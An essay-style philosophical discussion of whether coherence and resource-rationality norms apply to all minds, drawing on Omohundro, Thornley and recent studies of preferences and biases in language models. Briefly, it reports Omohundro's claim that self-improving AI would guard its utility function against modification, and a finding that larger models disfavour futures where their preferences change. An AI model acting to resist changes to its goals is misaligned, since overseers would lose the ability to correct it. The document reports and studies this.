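Posthumans who shared none of our ends would still have their own and could fail to achieve them. This suggests an argument for shared norms. An agent that breaks certain norms does worse by its own standards, so agents able to notice and correct their failures should come to obey those norms, whatever they want. The argument requires no theory of what minds are, nor does it require that the agent have a language or belong to a community.

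### Dutch books and money pumps

Suppose an agent is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it will not. If it treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20, and exactly one will pay out, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 40 per cent, it would lose the same amount by selling the two tickets. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

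A bookmaker could do the same to the traveller with her three clashing beliefs about Sunday and the last train. If she is 90 per cent confident of each belief, she will pay 90 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is true. Three tickets, one on each belief, cost her $2.70. At most two of the beliefs can be true, so she gets back at most $2 and loses at least 70 cents. No such set of bets can guarantee a loss for an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability.

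A money pump exploits preferences instead of credences. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee and tea to cocoa, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the exchange. She starts with tea and pays for coffee, then for cocoa, then for tea. She ends up with tea again, three pennies poorer, and is willing to repeat the trades.

### From preferences to expected utility

Many writers on AI draw a much larger conclusion from such examples, that a capable agent will maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A representation theorem states when we can describe an agent as choosing in this way. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities. We can describe an agent as maximising expected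 utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get Z in both cases.
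4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

An agent could satisfy all four without ever calculating a utility, so the theorem places no restriction on how it thinks.

Steve Omohundro, whose speculations gave Roden the idea of hyperplastic agents, thought that self-improving machines would end up satisfying these axioms. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design from von Neumann's economics. Omohundro reasoned that an agent without a consistent utility function has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for nothing in return, and that a machine able to rewrite itself will try to remove these vulnerabilities.

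Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, added that such machines would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions unless something counteracted this tendency. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a talk, gives the example of a program that wants to play both chess and checkers. Whenever it acts, it must decide which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other. An abstract on Omohundro's website (Self-Aware Systems, 2007) adds that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification.

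If Omohundro is right, hyperplastic agents would vary less than Roden supposes. Their power to change any part of themselves would lead them towards one kind of design, and we could predict something about their choices without attributing beliefs to them.

### Whether anyone offers the trades

An incoherent agent loses money to a money pump only if someone operates it. The philosopher Adam Bales points out that this requires a trader who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Such a trader could often cheat a perfectly coherent agent too, for instance by lying to it.

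Bales also observes that company boards survive fierce competition even though many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose a board's three directors rank plans X, Y and Z from best to worst. Alice's order is X, Y, Z; Bob's is Y, Z, X; and Carol's is Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are therefore circular even though each director's are coherent, yet the board may run the company well for decades.

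However, circular preferences can waste an agent's resources even without a trader. A robot that would rather be at site B than A, at C than B, and at A than C will burn its fuel driving in circles. Omohundro's argument is therefore quite strong where an agent meets the same choices repeatedly and each switch uses up something it cares about. Bales accepts a similarly limited claim, that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push advanced AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it meets often.

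Self-improvement might not remove a preference cycle, either. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and considers building a successor that differs only in preferring A to C. Bales notes that the successor would use resources to exchange C for A, which the original machine regards as a change for the worse. Reversing either of the other preferences would have a similar drawback. The machine might accept this drawback to stop trading in circles, but by its own standards coherence would still have a disadvantage, in addition to the computing it requires.

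Continuity has weaker support than the ban on cycles. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk of a particular catastrophe, however small, for an ordinary benefit. It may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of the catastrophe, and another penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. This may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants for each penny, so it does not suffer a guaranteed loss.

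### Agents with incomplete preferences

Critics of Omohundro's argument have been most effective when attacking the completeness axiom. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that people who cite theorems for the argument have misread them. They want a theorem showing that any agent we cannot describe as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley says that Omohundro overlooked completeness.

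An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot we add a dollar to. Someone who cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this second condition a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. The completeness assumption is easy to overlook because an agent offered X or Y has to end up with something. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) say in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life and that there is a good case for revising decision theory to cover them.

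An agent with a gap in its preferences seems open to a money pump. Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a one-dollar fee, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It holds A, and a trader offers to exchange A for B and then B for A−. The agent's preferences allow both exchanges, so it may end up with A− when it could have kept A.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps B. It can do this without acting against its preferences, because it does not prefer A− to B. It ends up with A or B, and it does not prefer any available option to either one.

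The policy also works for longer series of trades if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The agent then gives up an option only if it can reach something that is not worse, so it never has to choose between breaking the policy and acting against a preference. Without that foresight, it might find that all its remaining options were worse than one it had given up. Thornley would blame that outcome on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning, not its preferences.

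The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied with his own theorem in the discussion below Thornley's essay. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds. If it would pay to move from the first to the second and from the second to the third, and would return to the first for nothing, a trader could take it through this cycle repeatedly and profit each time. An agent that no trader can exploit in this way therefore has no such cycle. Thornley accepts the proof but says that it rules out only cycles, and Shah acknowledges that a price for every switch assumes completeness. They agree on most of the substance. Shah also thinks that such theorems cannot establish that AI is dangerous without a separate reason to expect it to have goals.

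Other critics say that Thornley's policy makes an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After giving up A, the agent treats B as better than A−, just as it would if it ranked all three. The critics are right about that series of trades, but not about the agent's choices in general. The agent might take A− over B on Monday, having never been offered A, and then take B over A in a fresh choice on Tuesday. No single utility function fits both choices, because A− would have to be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, yet the agent prefers A to A−. Its choices depend on what it has turned down before, but it need not lose anything because of this.

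### Whether any behaviour fails to maximise utility

A defender of expected utility could answer that the agent does have a utility function, but over its whole history and not just the item it ends up with. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* describes such functions, which can depend on every action an agent takes and every state of the world it meets. But if we allow these functions, we can describe almost any behaviour as maximising utility. The woman who paid three pennies to get her tea back may have wanted coffee at one o'clock, cocoa at two and tea at three, in which case she got what she wanted. We could even assign a utility of one to whatever an agent does and zero to everything else.

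We therefore need to know what posthumans care about before we can predict anything from the claim that they will maximise expected utility. The same essay argues that an agent with preferences about its own actions could in theory compete in finance with one that cares only about profit. If so, competition would not force every agent to care only about results.

The money pump has the same difficulty. The woman makes a mistake only if she wants to keep her money and does not care which drink she has at which time. We can ask her whether this is so, but with an unfamiliar mind we would have to guess what it wanted before we could say that it had lost anything, just as Davidson's linguist has to guess what a stranger believes before she can find him mistaken.

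### Measured preferences in language models

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They made 18 open and five proprietary language models choose between pairs of these outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and usually repeated each prompt ten times. They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). On this assumption, the probability of choosing x over y is

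P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for choices made by tossing a coin. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. As Omohundro would expect, larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues do not take this to show that the models resist such changes.

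These results are good evidence against frequent cycles but little evidence of whether the models' preferences are complete in Thornley's sense. Even a model with a preferential gap between two outcomes had to answer "A" or "B". Some models kept choosing the same letter regardless of the outcomes' order. The researchers treat this as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved the formula's fit. But a model with a gap might answer the same way. To distinguish indifference from a gap, researchers would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then reliably chose it.

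Later work partly confirms the trend. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and the more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings to the choices of seven models. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

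Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that each model has one ranking. They gave seven open models pairs of jokes, pairs of people whom a runaway car might kill, and factual comparisons of city populations and atomic half-lives. Suppose a model has a single ranking with random noise. If it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed. For example, gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

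Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model is like Alice, Bob and Carol's board, with different consistent rankings producing different answers. A mixture of rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from one in Gemma 4 31B to nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B.

This conflicts with *Utility Engineering* less than it seems to. A model can break the 80 per cent rule without having a cycle, and the models here were smaller than the largest ones in that paper. Some models also needed several rankings for city populations, which have a right answer, so not all of the inconsistency reflects competing values.

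Inconsistency can also cost money when software acts on a model's judgements. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the user indifferent between two offers. No model's answers fitted a single set of dollar values. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, but that $60 would compensate the user for taking the second instead of the first. A shopping program that acted on all three estimates could buy the first flight for $400, exchange it for the second and $60, and sell the second for $300, losing $40. Because the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, these results do not show that their own preferences are incoherent.

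### Whether the rankings guide behaviour

A utility function that never affected what a system did would not help predict its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. But models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so some outcomes did affect their work.

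Other experiments have found stronger links between preferences and behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation.

*AI Wellbeing*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that its separate measures of what is good or bad for a model agree more closely in larger models, and that models try to end bad experiences when they can. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared standard preference tests with three games in which a player's own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs and with the environment. The tests did not consistently predict how models played, but preferences inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others. Models may therefore have fairly stable dispositions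 that direct questions do not reveal.

Capable systems can also behave inconsistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error came from variation between attempts rather than from repeating the same mistake. In models released in 2025, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often not on hard ones. Consistency between attempts is a different kind of coherence from having orderly preferences, but Omohundro's argument needs both, since an agent that pursues a utility function must also act on it reliably.

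Even the evidence of growing coherence may not support Omohundro's explanation. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models come to have similar values because they learn from overlapping data. Models might also learn orderly preferences from that data, without first losing resources through incoherence and then correcting it. If so, their coherence is weak evidence that posthumans who had never learned from human writing would be coherent too.

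### How much the argument gives the bounded posthumanist

The case against circular preferences holds up best against these objections. An agent that repeatedly pays to switch between options, and wants to keep what it pays with, has good reason to avoid such preferences. If it also bets on its credences, it has reason to keep them consistent with the laws of probability. These constraints could apply even to posthumans who had nothing else in common with us.

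However, these reasons to be coherent depend on what an agent wants, which choices it faces and how much it loses through its mistakes. We do not learn of them by reflecting on human agency and extending the result to all agents, which is the method bounded posthumanists propose. Roden could accept them all, because he mainly requires an agent to keep itself going, and one that wastes its fuel is worse at that.

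The constraints also apply only to patterns of choice. A board can satisfy them by voting, and a solitary machine by following a table of instructions that it could never state or defend. Posthumans that never lost money to a money pump might still have no language or society and reach their decisions by a process that no human could follow.

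## How limits of time, memory and computing shape the norms

Dutch book arguments show what an agent can lose by being incoherent, but they leave out the time, memory and energy it would need to check its beliefs against one another and make them coherent. Every physical mind has a limited supply of all three. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that no such mind could meet the ideal norms.

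### Why no physical mind can be ideally rational

The simplest way to check whether beliefs are consistent is to write out a truth table. The table has one line for each way the basic claims could be true or false, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true. The traveller's three beliefs involve two basic claims, that today is Sunday and that the last train leaves at nine, so her table has four lines. No line makes all three beliefs true. Each further independent claim doubles the number of lines, so ten claims need 1,024 lines and 138 need about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

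Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. He found that even in twenty billion years, an estimate of the age of the universe at the time, it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions. Light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the full table would take about 62 billion years. Physicists now put the age of the universe at 13.8 billion years, which is too short even for 136 propositions. A computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more propositions in the same time.

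These figures apply to one slow method. Modern programs often settle much larger sets of claims by ruling out huge numbers of lines at once, but nobody has found a method that is quick for every set. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conjecture that some NP problems are outside P is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. If this is true, no general method for checking consistency is quick. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that, for beliefs that involve "all" and "some", no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

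Cherniak (1983) complained that philosophers almost always imagine believers with idealised memories, and gave Quine's model of human belief as an example. Psychologists commonly describe a large, mostly passive long-term memory and a small active one. A person is likely to notice a contradiction only when both beliefs are active together. Suppose the traveller read a month ago that engineers would close the line this weekend. She may plan her journey without recalling this, and so hold two contradictory beliefs. She could avoid this by searching everything she knows whenever she makes a plan, but the search would take so long that she could never act on the plan. Storing beliefs in compartments and searching only a few of them is a good policy, even though some contradictions go unnoticed.

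Cherniak concluded that an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that its beliefs and desires call for. It must make enough of them that attributing beliefs to it helps others predict what it will do. The standard must also be low enough for humans to meet, so closure and perfect consistency cannot be constitutive norms.

It is less clear whether every agent must make the same inferences. Cherniak thought this depends on which inferences a creature finds feasible, and what is easy for one creature might be hard for another. Evnine's *The Universality of Logic* argues that some logical abilities are universal, so no rational creature could find them too difficult. This agrees with Ludwig's reply to Stich that someone who could not infer p from "p and q" would lack the concept of "and". Even if Evnine is right, the universal abilities are likely to be simple and would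 put few limits on how an unfamiliar mind handled anything difficult.

### Counting the cost of thought

The ideal norms could still serve as standards for judging results. Most chess positions have a best move, although no player can work out what it is. But a player with ten minutes left also needs to know how long to think, and the ideal norms don't help her with that.

Resource rationality is an attempt to supply the missing norm. The usual theory of rational choice recommends the action with the highest expected utility, however the agent finds it. As Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains, a resource-rational agent also chooses among ways of thinking. It picks the computation c that gives the highest value of

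maxₐ E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c),

where a is an action, u(x) is the utility of its outcome x, and E_c is the expectation according to the probabilities that c produces. In words, the agent should choose the method whose best recommended action is worth most after it has paid for the thinking.

Suppose the traveller can plan her journey in two ways. Method X compares every route and finds a journey worth 10 on average, but it uses time and effort worth 4. Method Y is to take her usual train, which is worth 8 and uses time and effort worth 1. Y leaves her with 7 and X with only 6, so she should take the usual train. If better computing cut the time and effort for both methods to a tenth, X would leave 9.6 and Y 7.9, and she should compare the routes. X becomes the better method once the time and effort for both fall below two thirds of their original level.

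Minds with different limits should therefore reason differently under the same norm. A posthuman that never used rules of thumb might be following our norm with more computing power, and one that guessed more often than we do might be following it with less time.

The idea that a rational agent uses the best method its limits allow has two difficulties. An agent that worked out the best method before using it would have to spend time and computing on that calculation, then on deciding how long to spend on it, and so on. People and machines mostly avoid this because they already have methods from evolution, practice or training. The second difficulty is harder to resolve, because almost any way of thinking is the best one under some assumption about how much the agent minds using time, memory and computing. Someone who spends an hour choosing a sandwich may be irrational, or may enjoy choosing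 sandwiches. The formula therefore predicts little about an unfamiliar mind until someone has measured what resources its thinking uses, how much it minds using them, and what it wants. The claim that posthumans will maximise utility has the same problem.

### Whether limited minds find the same shortcuts

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected shared limits to produce similar minds. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that all problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, and so need ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also argues, in his "sparseness" principle, that some useful ideas have no simple rivals, so any mind searching through simple ideas will find the same ones.

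Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow experimented with Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols by following a finite list of rules. They went through the first few thousand machines, starting with those that had the shortest lists. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is a fragment of counting. Minsky inferred that an evolving mind would come across ordinary counting long before any alternative.

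He also asks readers to invent a number system without 4. If two and two make 5, then 5 is even, and 7 and 9 must be even too. Once the system works again, the inventor has renamed the old numbers without changing their properties.

Minsky's case is good for arithmetic but much weaker for objects, causes and goals. On objects, he argues that a scene with fifty features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that remembered only whole scenes would hardly ever see the same thing twice and could not learn. A mind must therefore ignore most differences, but there may be many ways to choose which ones. Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak" and concedes that they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when beings still worry about survival and control of the physical world, and posthumans might be well past those stages.

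Griffiths starts from similar limits and comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks human thought gets its particular character from limits on time, computing power and communication. A person gets less than a million hours of experience, has one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into anyone else's. So people need to learn from a few examples, break problems into parts, and rely on language, teaching and institutions to pool what individuals learn.

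Machines need not share these limits. Developers trained the language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths compares to one person talking without a break for over 5,000 years. Machines can also copy what they have learned directly to one another. Griffiths suggests that systems able to exchange their internal states directly might not need language or teaching. If so, people's inability to do this would help explain why human reasoning is so social, but that explanation gives us no reason to expect the same of every mind. Brandom could answer that he never claimed language was merely a way of passing information between people, but he would then have to show what else every thinker needs it for.

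Minsky and Griffiths disagree about subgoals. Minsky lists them first among the ingredients he expects any intelligent alien to use. Griffiths says they are "not a necessary part of intelligence", because a mind with enough computing power could plan all the way to its final goal. People who solve the Rubik's cube quickly use memorised sequences and intermediate stages, such as completing one side, and take about 50 moves. Computer searches have shown that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. Go experts have likewise found some moves by AI systems alien because they could see no particular aim behind them.

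Griffiths is right that a machine with enough computing power can solve some problems without the subgoals that people need. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a machine that can plan a whole puzzle in advance will still meet problems that it cannot. It will then need a shortcut, though not necessarily a human one. Go programs, for example, estimate how promising a position is without stating any subgoals. The limits Minsky describes therefore make it likely that every mind approximates, and Griffiths gives good reasons to think that minds with different resources will approximate differently.

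Griffiths also asks which machines would face all three human limits at once, and gives the example of a space probe that must manage its own power, act in time and communicate over a slow link. Roden's posthumans are more like this probe than a program in a data centre, because anything that has left the Wide Human has to find its own energy and look after itself. Becoming independent of us might therefore make a machine think more like a human in some respects, although its brain could still be vastly bigger than ours and easy to copy.

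### Biases in language models

Psychologists have catalogued the mistakes that human shortcuts produce. One is framing, where people choose differently when the same outcomes are described in another way. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, quote a classic example. Given $1,000, most people prefer a sure gain of $500 to an even chance of gaining $1,000. Given $2,000, most prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. In both cases, the choice is between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

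Bini and colleagues put questions like this to language models from four companies, mostly released in 2023 and 2024, and found that newer and larger models tended to answer more rationally about beliefs but more like humans about preferences. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave rational answers to two of ten questions about beliefs, the smaller of two newer models to five, and the larger to all ten. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. The researchers conjecture that more data and computing improve beliefs, while training on people's ratings makes preferences more human. The question sets are small, and the trend in preferences seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models value gambles closer to their expected utility.

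Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight human biases. They collected 2.8 million responses and found behaviour consistent with the bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of instances. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue from a review of research on biases in social thinking that models exaggerate human bias, and that this gets worse with each generation.

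Newer experiments that also record the direction of a bias have produced stranger results. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and one containing something that should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. Kraishan asked each question ten times and scored the shift between versions from −1 to +1, where a positive score meant a shift in the human direction.

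| Bias | Average score | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (pull of an irrelevant number) | +0.16 | Reliable, in the human direction |
| Framing | −0.34 | Reliable, against the human direction |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | Negative in all seven models, but the five scenarios disagree |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | Negative in all seven models, not reliable across scenarios |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | Negative in all seven models, not reliable across scenarios |
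| Availability | −0.04 | No clear effect |

A negative score does not always mean a worse answer. Kraishan notes that an agent that cared only about average winnings would produce the reversed pattern on the loss-aversion problems, so the models may have been less cautious than people on those problems. The framing result is harder to justify, because the models responded to the wording roughly as if they had learned the human bias and overcorrected for it.

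In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model built to make fast choices without writing out any reasoning. Its designers call it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for quick, intuitive thinking, but it mostly avoided the mistakes people make when they think that way. It answered each of nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts, and it rejected all 2,000 invitations to invest in a bad project, whether or not money had already gone into it. In a well-known framing problem, the share of people choosing the safe option falls from 72 to 22 per cent when the outcomes are described as losses, while Jev's share fell only from 100 to 97 per cent.

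The probabilities Jev reported were less steady than its choices. Framing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points in the well-known problem and lowered it by 11 points in a rewritten one. Jev also recommended a prison sentence for a shoplifter that was 0.3 months longer when an irrelevant roll of two dice totaled nine instead of three. The difference was about 2.5 months among the human participants in the original experiment.

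### Whether the biases come from people or from limits

A language model could have a bias because it learned it from human writing, or because any reasoner with limited resources would have it. Only the second kind of bias would give us much evidence about posthumans.

If a bias comes from saving effort, more effort should weaken it. Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people anchor because they start from the number in front of them and adjust it only until further adjustment is no longer worth the effort. Kraishan tested whether language models improve when they reason for longer, and found no reliable decline in any model's biases. One Claude model's written reasoning ranged from none to about 600 tokens on average, and the model anchored at every level. The test was weaker for the other models, because some didn't keep to the limits on their reasoning and one used nearly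 the same amount whenever it reasoned at all. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the models anchor to save effort.

Longer reasoning does help with some problems. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning on 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on the textbook exercises and 59 per cent on the counterintuitive problems, where step-by-step reasoning helped much more. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on these, with 84 per cent.

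Accuracy also fell by more than 20 per cent when Avena and colleagues disguised famous puzzles. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant is then more likely to win by switching. In the disguised version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one particular sheep, and the host cannot tell the two sheep apart. The host opens a door at random from the unchosen ones that hide a sheep, and reveals the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

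This time the contestant should stay, though several models told her to switch. If she first chose the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If she chose the car, he had only an even chance of revealing it, and if she chose the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it. Her first door is therefore twice as likely as the other closed door to hide the special sheep.

A shortage of computing does not explain that mistake very well. A hurried reasoner might guess, but only one that had met the famous puzzle would be so drawn to its answer. Jev is an even clearer example. Two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone, so a person is at least as likely to have a certain job as to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev respected this rule in all 500 answers to the classic version of the question. That was poor evidence that it followed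 the norm, because it broke the rule in all 500 answers to an adapted version, with an average reported confidence of about 95 per cent. In 15,000 further responses to 30 such tasks, it broke the rule 54 per cent of the time.

Training experiments can show when a model acquires its biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two small models, which had already learned from large amounts of text, separately on each of two sets of example instructions and answers. They repeated this with different random starting points and measured 32 biases. Models that shared their original training had more similar biases than models that shared only the later examples. Versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern.

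These biases mostly form early, but this does not show that they come from human text. The original models differed in design as well as in training text, and either difference could explain the result. Separating the two would take a capable reasoner that had never learned from people, and none of these experiments included one.

### How long people and models think

How a mind divides its effort may be better evidence about shared limits than its mistakes are. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. They timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' written reasoning. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, although nobody had designed the models to match human timing. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest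 tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives DeepSeek-R1's correlations with people as 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 across types, though the second figure rests on only seven averages. In Hu and Wang's own experiment with two open models, changing the setting for reasoning effort left the match almost unchanged. They infer that the models learned how to divide their effort from training that rewarded correct answers. In earlier work they describe, models that had only imitated the reasoning of such systems matched people less well, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64. This suggests that the match comes more from solving problems than from copying text.

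Dividing effort as people do does not show that the models think as people do. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) notes that systems with different internal workings can divide effort in similar ways if each adapts to the task. The match also varies by task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds a match when the task is to choose the best explanation, even after allowing for question length, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) finds no general match on tasks with invented words.

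People and models also differ in when they give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same coloured-grid puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failures, partly because some people stopped early. Models reasoned for longer in their failed attempts, which also contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm". People and models differed in the same direction on a test of intuitive reasoning. On a third test, about relations between things, longer attempts were more successful for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately.

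Wang relates the difference to what further work is likely to achieve and how much the thinker values that result, which are the quantities in the resource-rational formula. A person stuck on a puzzle gets bored and has other things to do, while a model has no competing tasks. If the model's training rewarded right answers and penalized extra tokens only slightly, it did little to teach the model when to stop. Researchers could test this explanation by increasing the penalty for each token during training and checking whether the model then abandons hopeless puzzles as early as people do.

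## Whether other minds could have concepts we cannot grasp

Two minds could follow the same norms, and even divide their effort in the same way, while thinking about different things. Suppose a machine that plans railway journeys sorts them into two groups and treats the groups differently, but nobody can say what the journeys in each group have in common. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, use the made-up word "gloobish" for a feature that an AI system picks out and we do not. If a traveller learns that all gloobish journeys end late and that hers is gloobish, she can infer that hers will too, without knowing what makes a journey gloobish. A machine that accepted both premises and denied the conclusion would be making the same mistake as a person who did so.

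People can also share concepts and disagree about norms. Classical and intuitionist mathematicians both know what pi and seven are, but they draw different conclusions about runs of sevens in pi. So a proof that every mind must be consistent would not show that we could understand every mind. Nor would a machine that uses unfamiliar distinctions be evidence against shared norms. The questions of shared concepts and shared norms overlap only for words such as "if" and "not", whose meanings seem to consist largely in the inferences they allow.

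### Four ways to lack a concept

The traveller might lack the concept of a gloobish journey only because she has not learned it yet. After a few hundred examples, she begins to sort journeys the way the machine does, as a chess beginner learns to recognise a strong square for a knight.

She might instead be able to describe the concept but never think with it. For example, engineers might give her a correct definition with a million clauses, and she could then have a computer check whether a journey is gloobish.

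Engineers might also locate the concept without being able to express it. They might find the part of the machine that responds to gloobish journeys, and see the machine's plans change when they alter that part, yet nobody could say what makes a journey gloobish. Finally, the machine might draw the distinction in a way that none of our experiments could detect, and then nobody would have a reason to invent the word "gloobish".

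An alien concept is a distinction that a mind represents and uses but that humans cannot adequately express in their own concepts. The traveller's unlearned concept is not alien, and we can choose whether to count the million-clause definition as expressing its concept "adequately". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count as alien only machine concepts that are "fundamentally alien and incomprehensible to humans", which excludes any that people could come to understand through effort, translation or good explanations.
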